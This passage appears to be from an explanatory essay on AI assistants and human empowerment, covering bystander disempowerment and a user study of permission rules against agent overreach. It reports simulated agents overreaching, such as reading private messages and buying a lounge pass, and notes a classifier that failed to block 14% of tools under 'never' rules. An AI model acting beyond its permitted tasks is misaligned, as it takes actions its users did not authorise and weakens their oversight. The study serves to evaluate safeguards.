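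Giving one person more options can also leave others with fewer. If an assistant moves the whole snack tray to its user's desk, the snacks become easier for the user to reach and harder for everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that assistants that maximise their user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. Earlier work on this kind of assistance had mostly left out bystanders or treated them as the user's opponents.

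*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026) proposed measuring the power of many people together, based on how well each person could attain a wide range of possible goals. This removes the need to guess which goal each person actually has, but the designer must still choose which goals to include and how to weigh one person's power against another's.

### Letting users write the rules

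Users can also set limits themselves, so that an assistant that misunderstands their preferences can't do certain things. Whether this works depends on the limits they choose. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background.

Each participant supervised a simulated agent through the same day of email, travel and other errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants used one of three systems:

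- The first asked them to approve or refuse every action.
- In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let 8 through and left 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- In the third, participants wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

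The rules didn't protect people better. They did worse than asking about every action.

| Measure | Approve every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

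After adjustment for differences between actions, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, though any reduction in total time was too small to be sure of.

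The main reason was that people rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered. The "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Only 15 went ahead because of an "allow" rule.

People were reluctant to commit themselves, as their choices about private information show. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask". Every action in the category turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without getting in the way of the agent's work. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, so it was reasonable to want to judge each case.

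It is less clear why they then approved so much. The approval rate may be high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach actions went ahead under user-written rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already been careful, but the study doesn't test this. People felt about equally in control with all three systems.

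Some of these approvals may have been what people wanted. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it. One such action was phoning the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 participants whose rules triggered a request to do so said yes. They authorised the call and may simply have found it useful. The day was also scripted, so nobody lost money or privacy by approving too much. The final sample wasn't fully randomised because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules system, but the result was similar without them.

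Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises what the rule covers. Yan also built a system in which a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulated test of "never" rules, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. The study participants didn't face this problem, because Yan had sorted their agent's actions by hand.

Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and proposing narrower rules based on what they approve, such as allowing messages to one person. This could make it easier to commit to a rule, but it would also turn repeated approvals into standing permission. For the fruit lover, that permission would be a mistake. Writing "never order doughnuts" would protect the preference they have on reflection, but if they write "ask" and give in as often as they did at the tray,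 they will approve a doughnut on 16 days out of 20, and the assistant will soon suggest that it stop asking.
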